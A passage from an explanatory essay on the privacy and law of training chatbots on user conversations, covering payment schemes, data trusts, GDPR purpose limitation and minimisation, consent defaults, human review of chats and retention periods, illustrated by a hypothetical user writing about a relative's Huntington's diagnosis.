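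Nobody outside the companies knows the real curve, because it depends on how much conversations add to a model. The formula also assumes that all conversations are alike. The millionth question about boiling an egg probably adds nothing, while Ruth's complaint might reveal a fault that few other users had reported. Equal payments would overpay the person who asked about the egg and underpay Ruth.

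The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides the total more fairly. It averages how much each conversation would add across every order in which the conversations could have arrived, so the payments add up to the full value of the pool. Calculating it exactly for billions of conversations is impossible in practice, because it would mean measuring models trained on far too many different subsets.

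### Bargaining as a group

If Ruth threatens to withhold her 100 conversations a year, OpenAI stands to lose about 4 cents, but if every user threatens to leave, it stands to lose $1 billion. That difference is the main argument for users bargaining together.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that individual sellers also do badly because copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They want organisations that represent large groups to negotiate with AI companies over payment, limits on how the data may be used, and reports on what the companies have done with it. Their proposal covers users' chatbot records as well as journalism and research. They ask governments to make clear that such groups do not break competition law, which normally forbids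 sellers from agreeing on a price.

Several kinds of organisation could do the negotiating. A data union bargains by threatening to withhold its members' data. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence developed the idea of a data trust, in which trustees manage members' data rights and have a legal duty to act in the members' interest. A data cooperative is run by its members. A trust for families with Huntington's disease could let OpenAI train on letters like Ruth's only if OpenAI first changed the personal details, and could forbid using them to price insurance. Many members might care more about those conditions than about being paid a cent.

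A strike by chatbot users would be easy to join, because ChatGPT users can switch off training and keep using the chatbot, whereas striking workers lose their wages. But on the illustrative curve above, a union of 9 million people, or 1 per cent of users, would cost OpenAI only about $400,000 a year by withdrawing, or 4 cents a member. Even if half of all users withdrew, the loss would be about $27 million out of $1 billion, because the remaining conversations would provide most of the same training value. A small group whose conversations are hard to replace, such as speakers of a minority language, could have more bargaining power than a large general union.

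Better ways to measure the value of data would help such groups but would not be enough. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point by citing labour rights, which workers won through decades of collective action rather than by calculating what each of them produced.

### Attempts to pay for conversations

No large chatbot company appears to pay consumers cash for their ordinary conversations, but some companies pay for data in kind. OpenAI gives free tokens to certain organisations that share their data, and Meta offers the discount described above. MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026) reports the same offer for Meta's coding agent. Meta does not seem to have published how many customers accept the offer.

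*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) cites WildChat, a project that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they consented to the collection of their conversations. The project gathered about a million conversations. This suggests that people will trade conversations for a service when the exchange is explicit, although those who came for a free chatbot may not resemble ChatGPT's paying users.

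The closest thing to direct payment is the ChatGPT Data Collective, which started in 2025. Members upload their exported ChatGPT history, and Techzine reports that they receive digital tokens based on the quantity and quality of their contributions. The tokens also let them vote on who may use the pool. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the collective works with Vana, whose creator, Anna Kazlauskas, wants users to decide how their data are "used and valued". There appear to be no public figures on what members have earned. Selling the data may also raise a legal problem, because OpenAI's terms forbid users to develop competing models with ChatGPT's replies, though the ban does not cover members' own messages.

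Verb, a company that opened a marketplace in August 2026, pays for other kinds of personal data. Users install a tracker on their phones, choose what it collects and set a price, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026). Verb excludes health data and text messages, so it probably wouldn't buy Ruth's letter. Axios also reports that earlier attempts to pay consumers directly for their data have struggled to catch on.

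### Objections to payment

The prices are so low that payment might not be worth the trouble. Supporters can reply that prices are low because the buyers set them, and that bargaining could also win better conditions. But payment reduces privacy whatever the price. To pay Ruth for her letter, OpenAI would have to keep a record that it was hers, whereas it now says that it separates conversations from accounts before training. Lanier's scheme, which traces contributions to a finished product, would have to keep such records permanently. A data dividend avoids the problem because it pays people without recording what they contributed.

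Payment could also lower the quality of the data. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues expect the opposite, and they might be right if buyers could recognise good conversations. But a flat rate per conversation would encourage people to have a chatbot write thousands of them.

A more serious worry is that poor people would sell their privacy while rich people kept theirs. A few cents would tempt nobody, but Meta's standard price for input is more than twelve times the price for customers who share their data, so a student on a tight budget has a strong reason to share. European regulators have dealt with a similar problem in advertising. In 2024 the EDPB concluded that large platforms usually cannot obtain valid consent if they only let users choose between paying a fee and being tracked.

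Supporters of payment point out that poor people already give their conversations away and would be better off with the money. This is true as long as the price does not change what they reveal. If buyers paid more for conversations about illness or debt, the people with the most to lose would have the strongest reason to share them. A trust could refuse to sell such conversations, and a dividend would not give anyone a reason to reveal more.

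Small developers might also be unable to pay. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates that the text behind many recent models would have cost more than $10 billion to write, even at low wages, and warns that only the richest organisations could afford it. That estimate covers all the text used in training, whereas payments for conversations would grow with the number of users, so a small company would owe much less than OpenAI.

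Ownership is least able to answer the objection about Martin. If conversations were property, Ruth could sell his diagnosis along with her own sentences, and he could neither claim a share of the money nor stop the sale. Splitting the money would not help, because he may not want to sell at all. A trust could act for him only if he joined it. The GDPR protects him better than a rule making Ruth the owner of everything she wrote. Users can still be paid while his rights are respected if they sell only what concerns themselves.

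## The case for limits that consent cannot waive

Under an opt-in rule, Ruth decides whether OpenAI may train on her letter, and under a property rule she is also paid if she agrees. Both rules require her to judge what might follow from giving a company Martin's diagnosis, which few people could do. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to limit what the company may do, whatever its users have agreed to or sold. In *Murky Consent* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove compares this to supermarkets, where shoppers may buy unhealthy food but cannot agree to buy tainted food.

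### Consent as a weak licence

Consent makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when an invitation turns a trespasser into a guest. Solove argues that consent to data use rarely makes that use permissible, because people who click "accept" usually know little more than people who never open the settings. In 2025, OpenAI let people who shared a chat by link tick a box that allowed search engines to list it. King and colleagues note that the company removed the feature after a public backlash, even though users had ticked the box themselves.

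Solove thinks opt-in can make things worse, because a company with recorded consent may use the data more boldly than one that relies on silence. He has the same worry about payment, since a company that has openly bought people's data may feel entitled to it. In a summary of his earlier work, he adds that harm often comes from combining many pieces of data over time. Ruth's letter, her question about life insurance and her question about having children might each seem harmless. Together they suggest that she fears she has the gene, and no single consent request could have warned her of that.

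He would keep consent but treat it as a weak licence, which four duties limit:

- The company must ask in a way that suits the risk, so an opt-out may be enough when little is at stake.
- It must not use data in ways people would not reasonably expect.
- It must put their interests before its own.
- It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

Solove uses AI training to illustrate the second duty. If users would not reasonably expect it, a company could not justify it by adding a line to its privacy notice, even if users clicked to accept. Under these duties, OpenAI could probably train on a question about boiling an egg, but it would struggle to justify training on Ruth's letter even if she had clicked yes.

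### Contextual integrity

The second duty depends on knowing what people may reasonably expect. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that each social setting has its own norms about information, and that breaking them violates privacy. Some norms govern what people may reveal, and others govern where the information may go next. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the example of a doctor who may describe a patient's symptoms to a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but may not give the patient's name.

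Nissenbaum's *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* reviews the developed theory, in which a flow of information has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and the terms on which it passes. Ruth sent OpenAI Martin's diagnosis on the implied terms that the company would use it to write her letter. Project Lily adds a recipient, and training changes the terms. The theory gives Martin a claim that neither consent nor ownership gave him, because its norms apply to information about him, whoever has the account.

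The norms for chatbots are harder to identify because ChatGPT appeared only in 2022, whereas medical confidentiality is centuries old. If all the large companies train by default for long enough, users may come to expect it, and that expectation would then seem to justify the practice. Nissenbaum (2011) resists this in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* by warning against treating the internet as mainly a place of commerce. On her approach, a conversation about illness should follow the norms of health care wherever it takes place. That works well for someone describing symptoms to a chatbot, but Ruth's letter belongs at once to health care, family life and work, which have different norms.

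### Purpose limitation

The GDPR's closest equivalent to contextual integrity is purpose limitation, which bans reusing data for an incompatible purpose and requires a company to specify its purpose by the time it collects the data. The main guidance is still *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), which the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's forerunner, wrote about an earlier directive with the same rule. The regulators thought that phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. "Improve model performance" is hardly more precise, though the text under Ruth's setting at least mentions training.

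If OpenAI clearly announced training before Ruth typed her letter, it collected the letter for two purposes from the start and is not reusing it for a new one. It must still justify each purpose. Compatibility becomes a question if the notice was too vague or the company later thinks of a new use. Where a notice is misleading, the Working Party wanted the real purposes determined from the facts and people's reasonable expectations.

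Anthropic faced the second situation in 2025, when it dropped its promise not to train on users' chats by default. It avoided most of the difficulty by leaving out old chats unless the user resumed them, but a resumed chat can include messages the user wrote under the old promise.

#### The five factors

The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR* lists the factors a company must consider under Article 6(4): the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards. The table applies these factors to three uses of Ruth's letter, assuming OpenAI collected it only to write her a draft.

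| Factor | Evaluation: putting her request to new models | Training: adjusting the general model | Advertising: choosing adverts for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Close, if the test checks for the fault she reported | Looser, because the model also serves programmers and cooks | None |
| Context | Users expect a company to check its product | Fewer expect their words to shape strangers' replies | She wanted help, not offers |
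| Nature of the data | Health data about Martin and Ruth | The same | The same |
| Consequences | A human tester might recognise the family | The model might, very rarely, reproduce details | Adverts might reveal her fears to anyone who saw her screen |
| Safeguards | A small sample, scoring by software, early deletion | Changing the job and the illness | Few, because the advert has to reach Ruth herself |

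Advertising fails this test because an advert based on Ruth's letter has to be targeted at her, so de-identification can't protect her. It can protect her in evaluation and training, which don't require knowing who she is. Evaluation would probably pass with the safeguards in the table. Training on a question about eggs should pass too, but training on Ruth's letter is doubtful unless OpenAI first changes the details that identify her family. Even if a use passed, the GDPR's separate ban on using health data would still apply to all three uses while the letter revealed Martin's illness.

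The closest precedent for evaluation is a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a technical fault in 2018, Digi copied customers' details into a test database, which it failed to delete. A hacker looking for security weaknesses got into the copy the following year. In October 2022 the CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice, found a concrete link between fixing such errors and providing the service customers had paid for, but ruled that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required. OpenAI could rely on the ruling to test a fix for condescending drafts, but it would have a weaker case for keeping Ruth's letter in a permanent test set for models that did not yet exist when she wrote it.

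Lawyers differ on how demanding the test is. *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, suggests that meeting even one factor may be enough, whereas the Working Party wanted regulators to assess all the relevant circumstances. A later judgment, quoted in Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, favours the stricter reading. The court required "a concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" and respect for people's legitimate expectations in the new use.

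Consent can waive part of purpose limitation. *Further processing of personal data*, from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, explains that the compatibility test does not apply when the person has consented to the new purpose. OpenAI could therefore avoid the test by getting Ruth's consent, though that would not cover Martin.

### Data minimisation

The GDPR's rule on data minimisation applies on every legal basis, including consent. Article 5, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, limits a company to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, adds that there must be no other reasonable means of achieving the purpose, a requirement much like the necessity test for legitimate interests.

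The rule first limits which conversations a company may use. Suppose OpenAI wants to know how often users reject a draft as condescending. If the true rate is p and the company checks n randomly chosen drafts, its estimate will usually fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the truth. With a rate of 5 per cent, 10,000 drafts give a margin of about 0.4 percentage points, and a million drafts reduce it to 0.04. The first margin is surely good enough for deciding whether to fix the fault, so OpenAI could not easily justify using billions of conversations to measure it.

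Training has no such stopping point. If the purpose is just to improve the model, a company can always argue that more conversations might help. Minimisation therefore restrains training only when the company has stated a narrow purpose, such as improving the tone of personal letters. King and colleagues doubt that regulators can easily enforce the rule against companies that build general-purpose products with as much data as possible.

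The rule also limits how much of each conversation a company may use. To learn why Ruth disliked the draft, OpenAI needs her request and the draft, but not the clinic's letter she uploaded. A Project Lily reviewer scoring tone does not need a summary of her memories, though one checking whether ChatGPT used them well might. Training on the whole conversation whenever someone presses thumbs-down therefore uses more of it than most complaints require.

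### A duty of loyalty

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, base their argument on the relationship between the company and the user. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), they propose requiring companies to act in the best interests of people who expose their data to them. Hartzog (2023) recommended this to the US Senate as the way to stop developers of language models from exploiting users' data. In an essay included in his submission, he and Richards explain that the duty applies within a relationship and forbids the company from benefiting itself in ways that leave the trusting person worse off.

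They would start with a general rule against uses of data that "significantly conflict" with the best interests of the people who trusted the company with that data. They would then add specific rules for the situations in which companies have most to gain from disloyalty. In one of their examples, an app would be disloyal if it let drug companies target people who are currently in hospital, but probably not if it showed ordinary drug adverts.

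OpenAI could still train on some conversations under this duty. The duty allows companies to profit, and Hartzog and Richards measure best interests mainly across users as a group, who benefit if the chatbot writes better letters. But OpenAI would find it harder to show that keeping the illness and the job in Ruth's letter served users' interests if a version without those details would work as well.

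The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company cannot be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Hartzog and Richards answer convincingly that directors must already pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would come first.

A more serious gap is that loyalty protects people who trusted the company, and Martin never did. Hartzog and Richards accept that some rules must apply even when a person has no relationship with the company. Such rules matter most for text scraped from the web, whose writers may never have dealt with the company. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every established privacy principle, including purpose limitation and minimisation, even when the text is public. Those principles provide most of the protection for Martin's diagnosis, while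 loyalty adds some further protection for Ruth's own words.

### Doctors, lawyers and privilege

Doctors and lawyers already owe duties of loyalty and confidentiality, some of which their patients and clients cannot waive. An American lawyer may not represent both sides in the same lawsuit, even if both consent. But these professions may reuse more of what they learn from patients and clients than people might expect. A lawyer can use what she learned in one case to help her next client, as long as she doesn't reveal the first client's secrets or harm that client. American hospitals can use patients' records to assess and improve their own care without asking each patient.

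OpenAI could therefore learn from Ruth's rejected draft even under a professional standard, but it would not be allowed to show the letter to people who had no need to see it or let the model repeat it. Preventing repetition is harder for a company than for a lawyer, because a lawyer knows which part of her experience is secret.

In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed borrowing a different part of this tradition. He argued that conversations with an AI should have something like the legal privilege that covers conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. A court had recently ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times.

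Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court, and the client can choose to waive it. If Ruth sued the school for refusing her Thursdays off, privilege could stop the school from obtaining her chats and spare OpenAI some costly demands from courts. It would not stop OpenAI from training on the chats, giving them to reviewers or using them to choose adverts. Lawyers are restricted in their own use of a client's secrets by a separate duty of confidentiality.

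A company's use of conversations can also weaken a user's claim that they are privileged. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect the exchanges, train on them and disclose them to others. Lawmakers could build on this by granting privilege only to conversations that the company keeps out of training and human review, apart from safety checks. A company that wanted to offer privileged chats would then have to accept those limits. The privilege should belong to the user, since people who sue a chatbot company for harming them may need their conversations as evidence.

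### Paternalism, vagueness and research

Limits that nobody can waive will sometimes stop people from doing what they want. Solove takes this seriously and rejects a system in which the government decides every permissible use of data. He would forbid unreasonable risks but let people make bad bargains, much as American regulators keep drugs off the market when the benefits don't justify the risks and let patients choose among the rest. The objection that such limits are paternalistic is strong when someone writes only about herself and, after some thought, wants to share it. It is weak in Martin's case, because a limit that protects his diagnosis overrides Ruth's click, not a choice of his own.

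Words such as "loyalty" and "reasonable" also leave companies unsure what the law requires. The essay by Hartzog and Richards cites the law professor James Grimmelmann, who thinks a ban on self-dealing would cover either absurdly little or absurdly much on digital platforms. Hartzog and Richards's specific rules are meant to address this problem. Solove prefers to leave some uncertainty, because a company that might be breaking the law will handle data more carefully. But OpenAI can cope with uncertainty more easily than a small developer without a legal department. A rule against choosing adverts from conversations about health, or a deadline for deleting test copies, would restrain both and be easier to enforce.

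Strict limits could also block useful research. Conversations with carers might show how early families notice that someone with Huntington's disease is losing judgement. Hartzog would allow more freedom for health research in the public interest than for marketing, and Article 5 of the GDPR treats reusing data for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. A company might claim that training a model counts as research or statistics. That claim would be weak if the only result were a better paid product, but more plausible for a published study that other scientists could check. Minimisation would still apply to that study, so the researchers could ask when carers first noticed a change without learning that one of them teaches chemistry.

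## Does leaving a setting switched on count as a choice?

Ruth left "Improve the model for everyone" switched on for a month after she wrote about Martin. People who defend training by default can say she was taking part until she decided to stop. People who want companies to ask first can reply that she may not have known about the setting, in which case leaving it on didn't show what she wanted. The two sides disagree about whether users know what the setting does and can easily change it. These facts matter in Europe even when a company relies on legitimate interests, because regulators consider what users could reasonably expect and how easily they could refuse.

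### How much the starting position matters

Experiments show that a privacy setting's default strongly affects what people seem to want. In *To Opt-In or Opt-Out?* (2001), Steven Bellman, Eric Johnson and Gerald Lohse asked people who had filled in an online health survey whether they would accept invitations to more surveys. When people had to tick a box to receive invitations, 48 per cent agreed, whereas 96 per cent stayed in when they had to tick a box to avoid them.

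In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein found a similar effect when money was involved. They gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that they could use anonymously or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to them, then offered to swap it for the other card. Although both groups had the same two options, 52 per cent of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only about 10 per cent of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

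*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), combined 58 experiments on defaults with more than 73,000 participants in total. The average effect was about two thirds of a standard deviation, roughly enough to raise agreement from 50 to 75 per cent. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation. A user who leaves a setting on because they assume OpenAI chose it sensibly is trusting OpenAI, which is different from deciding to share conversations.

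A simple model shows why the share of users who leave a setting on says little about how many approve of it. Let w be the share who would agree to training if asked plainly, k the share who know about the setting, and a the share of those people who would bother to change it if it did not suit them. Under an opt-out system, the share of users with the setting on is

1 − (1 − w) × k × a.

Under an opt-in system, it is

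w × k × a.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of users would agree to training, 40 per cent know about the setting, and half of those who know would change it if it didn't match their wishes. An opt-out system would then have 88 per cent of users taking part and an opt-in system 8 per cent, although the users and their wishes are the same. The gap is 1 − k × a, where k is the share of users who know about the setting and a is the share of those who would act, so it doesn't depend on how many would agree. If everyone knew and acted, both systems would give the true figure of 40 per cent.

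Under this model, companies cannot treat 88 per cent as evidence of approval, nor can privacy groups treat 8 per cent as evidence that people object. Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into the model, because none of the large chatbot companies appears to publish the share of its users who have opted out. Each company must have this figure, since it needs to know whose conversations to leave out. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its 2025 pop-up either.

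Apple's tracking prompt is the closest large-scale example of asking people a plain question. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, with one button to allow it and another to refuse. The analytics firm Flurry estimated in 2022 that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed it. More people might agree to chatbot training, because the data stay with a company they already use and may improve a product they like. On the other hand, tracking someone's shopping reveals less than Ruth's letter revealed to ChatGPT.

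### Whether users know

Companies explain training in their privacy policies and help pages, but few people read them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* by inviting 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. Of all the students, 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

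These were students joining a network for a study, so they may have been less careful than someone deciding whether to trust a company with medical details. But surveys of the general public have found similar habits. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 American adults, 56 per cent said they frequently clicked "agree" without reading a privacy policy, and 67 per cent said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data.

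The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from a 2024 survey of 3,270 adults in Britain, reported in Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and most of these regular users did not know that companies could train on their conversations or that they could opt out. More people may know now, after Anthropic's pop-up and the press coverage of Project Lily, but it would take a new survey to find out. There appears to be no published survey on whether users know about human review. Cox asked someone who reads users' prompts for work, who answered "No" and doubted that users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations, but this is only one person's impression.

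Even users who know about the setting may not know everything it covers. If it is on, OpenAI may also use their conversations with customer support to improve its models, so a complaint to support about a privacy problem could become training data.

Many people learn about these settings from journalists. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) explained to Scripps News readers how to opt out of training on the most popular chatbots. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study of six companies' policies, recommended removing personal information from medical files before uploading them and checking companies' policies regularly. She also pointed out that outsiders cannot see what companies remove from conversations before training. Users who find the setting therefore still have to decide without knowing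 much about what happens when it is on.

Defenders of the default have a better case on whether users are free to change the setting. Ruth only had to open ChatGPT's settings, select "Data controls" and turn off one switch. She lost nothing by doing so, but when Zhang and colleagues did the research for *"It's a Fair Game"* (2024), people who used ChatGPT's switch to stop training also lost their chat history. The researchers interviewed 19 chatbot users and concluded that mistaken ideas about how chatbots work and the design of the interfaces kept them from understanding the risks.

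Defenders can also argue that ignoring the setting is reasonable for people with little at stake. Someone who only asks about boiling eggs would gain almost nothing by looking for it, while Ruth, who had more to lose, found and used it. This is a good argument for the first kind of user but a weaker one for Ruth, because she found the setting too late.

### Anthropic's pop-up

In August 2025, Anthropic asked its existing users whether it could train on their conversations. TechCrunch described a pop-up with the heading "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" and a large black "Accept" button. A switch allowing training appeared below the button in smaller print, and Anthropic had already set it to "On". Users could postpone the decision until the deadline by choosing "Not now".

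Users could agree to training with one click on "Accept", without reading about it. To refuse, they had to notice the switch, turn it off and click "Accept". According to heise's *Opt-out required*, the same switch controlled whether Anthropic kept their data for five years, a period the company justified on the grounds that a model takes 18 to 24 months to develop.

Two of the deceptive designs listed in the EDPB's 2023 guidelines on social media interfaces closely resemble the pop-up. "Deceptive snugness" means enabling the most data-invasive option by default, because people tend to keep default settings. "Hidden in plain sight" means using size, colour or placement to draw attention away from the more protective option. The guidelines concern social networks and do not bind courts, but the designs work the same way on any screen.

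California's privacy regulations require symmetry between the choices a company offers, so a "yes" button that is larger or more eye-catching than the "no" button breaks the rules. A design that undermines people's ability to choose can be a "dark pattern" even if the company did not intend it to be. Anthropic's pop-up had no "no" button. But the regulations govern how a company obtains consent, and Anthropic could reply that California did not require consent for this use.

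A deception claim would be harder to win in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a design is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. In 2017 the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and New Jersey over sets that recorded what people watched. Vizio had switched the feature on by default and called it "Smart Interactivity", which did not indicate that viewing was recorded. Anthropic, by contrast, stated on its label that the switch allowed training.

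Anthropic's pop-up therefore told people clearly about the change but was a poor way to ask for their consent. It showed the word "train" to every existing user who returned, whereas ChatGPT's switch is on by default and sits in a menu. But the number of users who left Anthropic's setting on isn't a reliable count of those who agreed. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, by Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi and colleagues (2020), estimated that a similar design, which removed the refuse button from the first page of a cookie notice, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants and was about cookies, so the figure may not carry over to chatbots. Two equal buttons, one allowing training and one refusing it, would have avoided the problem.

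### What OpenAI told users about human review

Project Lily made the question of what users knew more pressing, because someone who expects software to process a conversation may not expect a person to read it. Constantin reports that 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before the article appeared on 14 September 2026, and later pointed to a help page.

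One of OpenAI's two relevant help pages explains how the company uses data to improve model performance. Its section on the process says that OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training data and uses the data to understand users' needs. The versions dated March 2026 and stored in August do not mention human readers. Someone who wanted to know what the "Improve the model for everyone" setting involved would naturally have looked there, and would have learned nothing about contractors.

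The other page covers consumer data in general. In June 2026, three months before the article, it already had a section headed "Authorized human access to content". In the current version, OpenAI lists model performance among the reasons for access, and says it logs all access and trains staff in security and privacy. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the same reasons in June.

A report on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) conflicts with this. It says the page OpenAI pointed to was at least two years old, and that OpenAI updated its help page after the article without mentioning human review. The writer may have been looking at the page on model performance, since the consumer data page does now mention human review.

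OpenAI can fairly say that it disclosed human access before the article, but few users would have connected that disclosure with Project Lily, given where it appeared and how it was worded. The current section of the help page refers to a "limited number" of authorised staff and service providers who open content "only as needed". A reader might picture an engineer occasionally opening a chat to investigate a fault, whereas Cox describes hundreds of contractors reading a "massive stream" of prompts.

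In its guidelines on transparency, the Article 29 Working Party said people should not have to search for information about how a company uses their data, or be surprised later by what the company has done with it. OpenAI's help page falls short on both counts. One line beside the training switch, like the notice Google shows Gemini users, would have come much closer to meeting this standard.

#### The class action

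Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI within days, apparently on 16 September. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The case is a proposed class action, so the two users need a judge's permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. There appears to be no public report of a ruling or of a formal answer from OpenAI in court. Its public reply has been the help page and its statement that it filters out personal information before reviewers see a prompt.

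The figure of "millions" is plausible. If 500 reviewers each read 50 conversations a day for 250 days, they would read 6.25 million in a year. If ChatGPT's 900 million users had 100 conversations each that year, the reviewers would read about one conversation in 14,400, and the chance that they read at least one of a typical user's conversations would be about 0.7 per cent. Apart from the number of users, these figures are invented, but they show how both sides could be right, because reviewers could read conversations from about six million people even though they would be unlikely to read any one user's.

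The case may depend on whether users consented through OpenAI's terms and help pages. A similar question arose in *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), where Chrome users complained that Google had collected their data although they had not linked the browser to their Google accounts. Google argued that they had consented through its general privacy policy. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the trial judge should have asked whether a reasonable user who read Google's disclosures would have understood them as consent to that particular collection.

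On that test, OpenAI's strongest evidence would be its warning about entering sensitive information and its list of reasons for access, if that list was on the page when the two users were typing. The users' strongest evidence would be the page on model performance, where OpenAI explained the process without mentioning the people who read conversations. The users would have a much stronger claim if they had opted out and contractors had read their later conversations anyway, because OpenAI has promised that this will not happen.

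### Reports that the ChatGPT switch turned itself back on

Treating the default as a choice also depends on the setting staying where users put it. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that theirs had not. The main account is The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog that collects complaints about AI. It summarises a discussion on 9 and 10 September on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

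The person who started the discussion had turned off training, noted the date and later found it on again. Another user had turned it off the week before and found it on that morning. A third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee wrote that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but did not explain the reports.

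Nobody has verified these reports, and there is no evidence that OpenAI turned the setting back on deliberately. Some users may have misremembered, or changed the setting on a different account. The blog suggests that the setting may not survive some app updates or subscription changes, which would fit what the third user described. People whose setting stayed off have less reason to join the discussion, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common the problem is.

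OpenAI did reply to a related complaint. Users can opt out either with the switch or through a request in the company's privacy portal, and on 9 September the developer Edoardo Contente argued that having two routes made it look as if turning off the switch might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said either route was enough, which matches OpenAI's documentation. But if a software developer misread the setting, it is unlikely to be clear to Ruth.

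If the reports are accurate, even an informed user's switch may not reflect what that user wants. Suppose Ruth's switch had come back on after an update and she noticed three weeks later. OpenAI could have trained on everything she wrote in between. A dated record of every change, visible to the user, would help show whether Ruth or an update had turned the switch on.

In September 2025, a San Francisco jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million to people who had turned off a tracking setting called Web & App Activity, because the company had kept collecting data about their use of other companies' apps. ChatGPT users bringing a similar claim would first have to show that their setting had been off, and the best evidence would be in OpenAI's own records.

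## Can a conversation be withdrawn or made anonymous?

Ruth turned off training and deleted her chat a month after she wrote about Martin. By then, OpenAI could have masked identifying details in a copy, shown it to a contractor or trained a model on it. A company can delete a person's conversation as long as it can tell whose it is. After it cuts the link to the account, Ruth's privacy depends on how well it has hidden her identity and how much of the text its models can reproduce.

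### How long companies keep conversations

The table gives the current periods for consumer accounts. Its sources are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Microsoft's FAQ on its Copilot chatbot, and Meta's *Privacy Policy* and instructions for deleting chats with its AI.

| Company | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | Copies that can last longer |
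|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Gone from its systems within 30 days | De-identified copies, and chats it needs for security or legal reasons, with no limit stated |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Gone from its storage within 30 days | De-identified copies for up to 5 years if training is on; feedback for 5 years; flagged chats for up to 2 years |
| Google | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Gone, unless a human reviewer has read it | Reviewed chats for up to 3 years |
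| Microsoft | 18 months | The user can delete a chat at any time | No separate period listed |
| Meta | No fixed period | Gone from the user's history, with no deadline for Meta's own copy | No fixed period |

Temporary chats have shorter limits, up to 30 days at OpenAI and 72 hours at Google. Anthropic's 30-day period starts when the user deletes a chat, according to its help page. Its 2025 notice about new terms could suggest that every chat disappears after a month, because it told people who refused training that they would keep the "existing 30-day data retention period". Meta decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis", so its users cannot work out a deletion date.

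### What Ruth's opt-out and deletion reach

Suppose Ruth wrote to ChatGPT on 1 September. OpenAI made a masked copy on 10 September, separated it from her account, and on 20 September began a training run that included it. On 1 October she turned off training and deleted the chat.

Ruth's opt-out covers what she writes from 1 October onwards. Deleting the chat removes it from her account at once and removes the original from OpenAI's systems by 31 October. Neither step affects the masked copy, which falls under OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats, or the model trained in September. If ChatGPT saved the clinic's letter to her file library, the letter also remains, because deleting a chat does not delete files saved separately.

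If she had deleted the chat on 5 September, OpenAI would have had no masked copy to keep. So the date when the company cuts the link matters more than the date when she objects, and OpenAI does not say on its retention page how soon after a conversation it does this.

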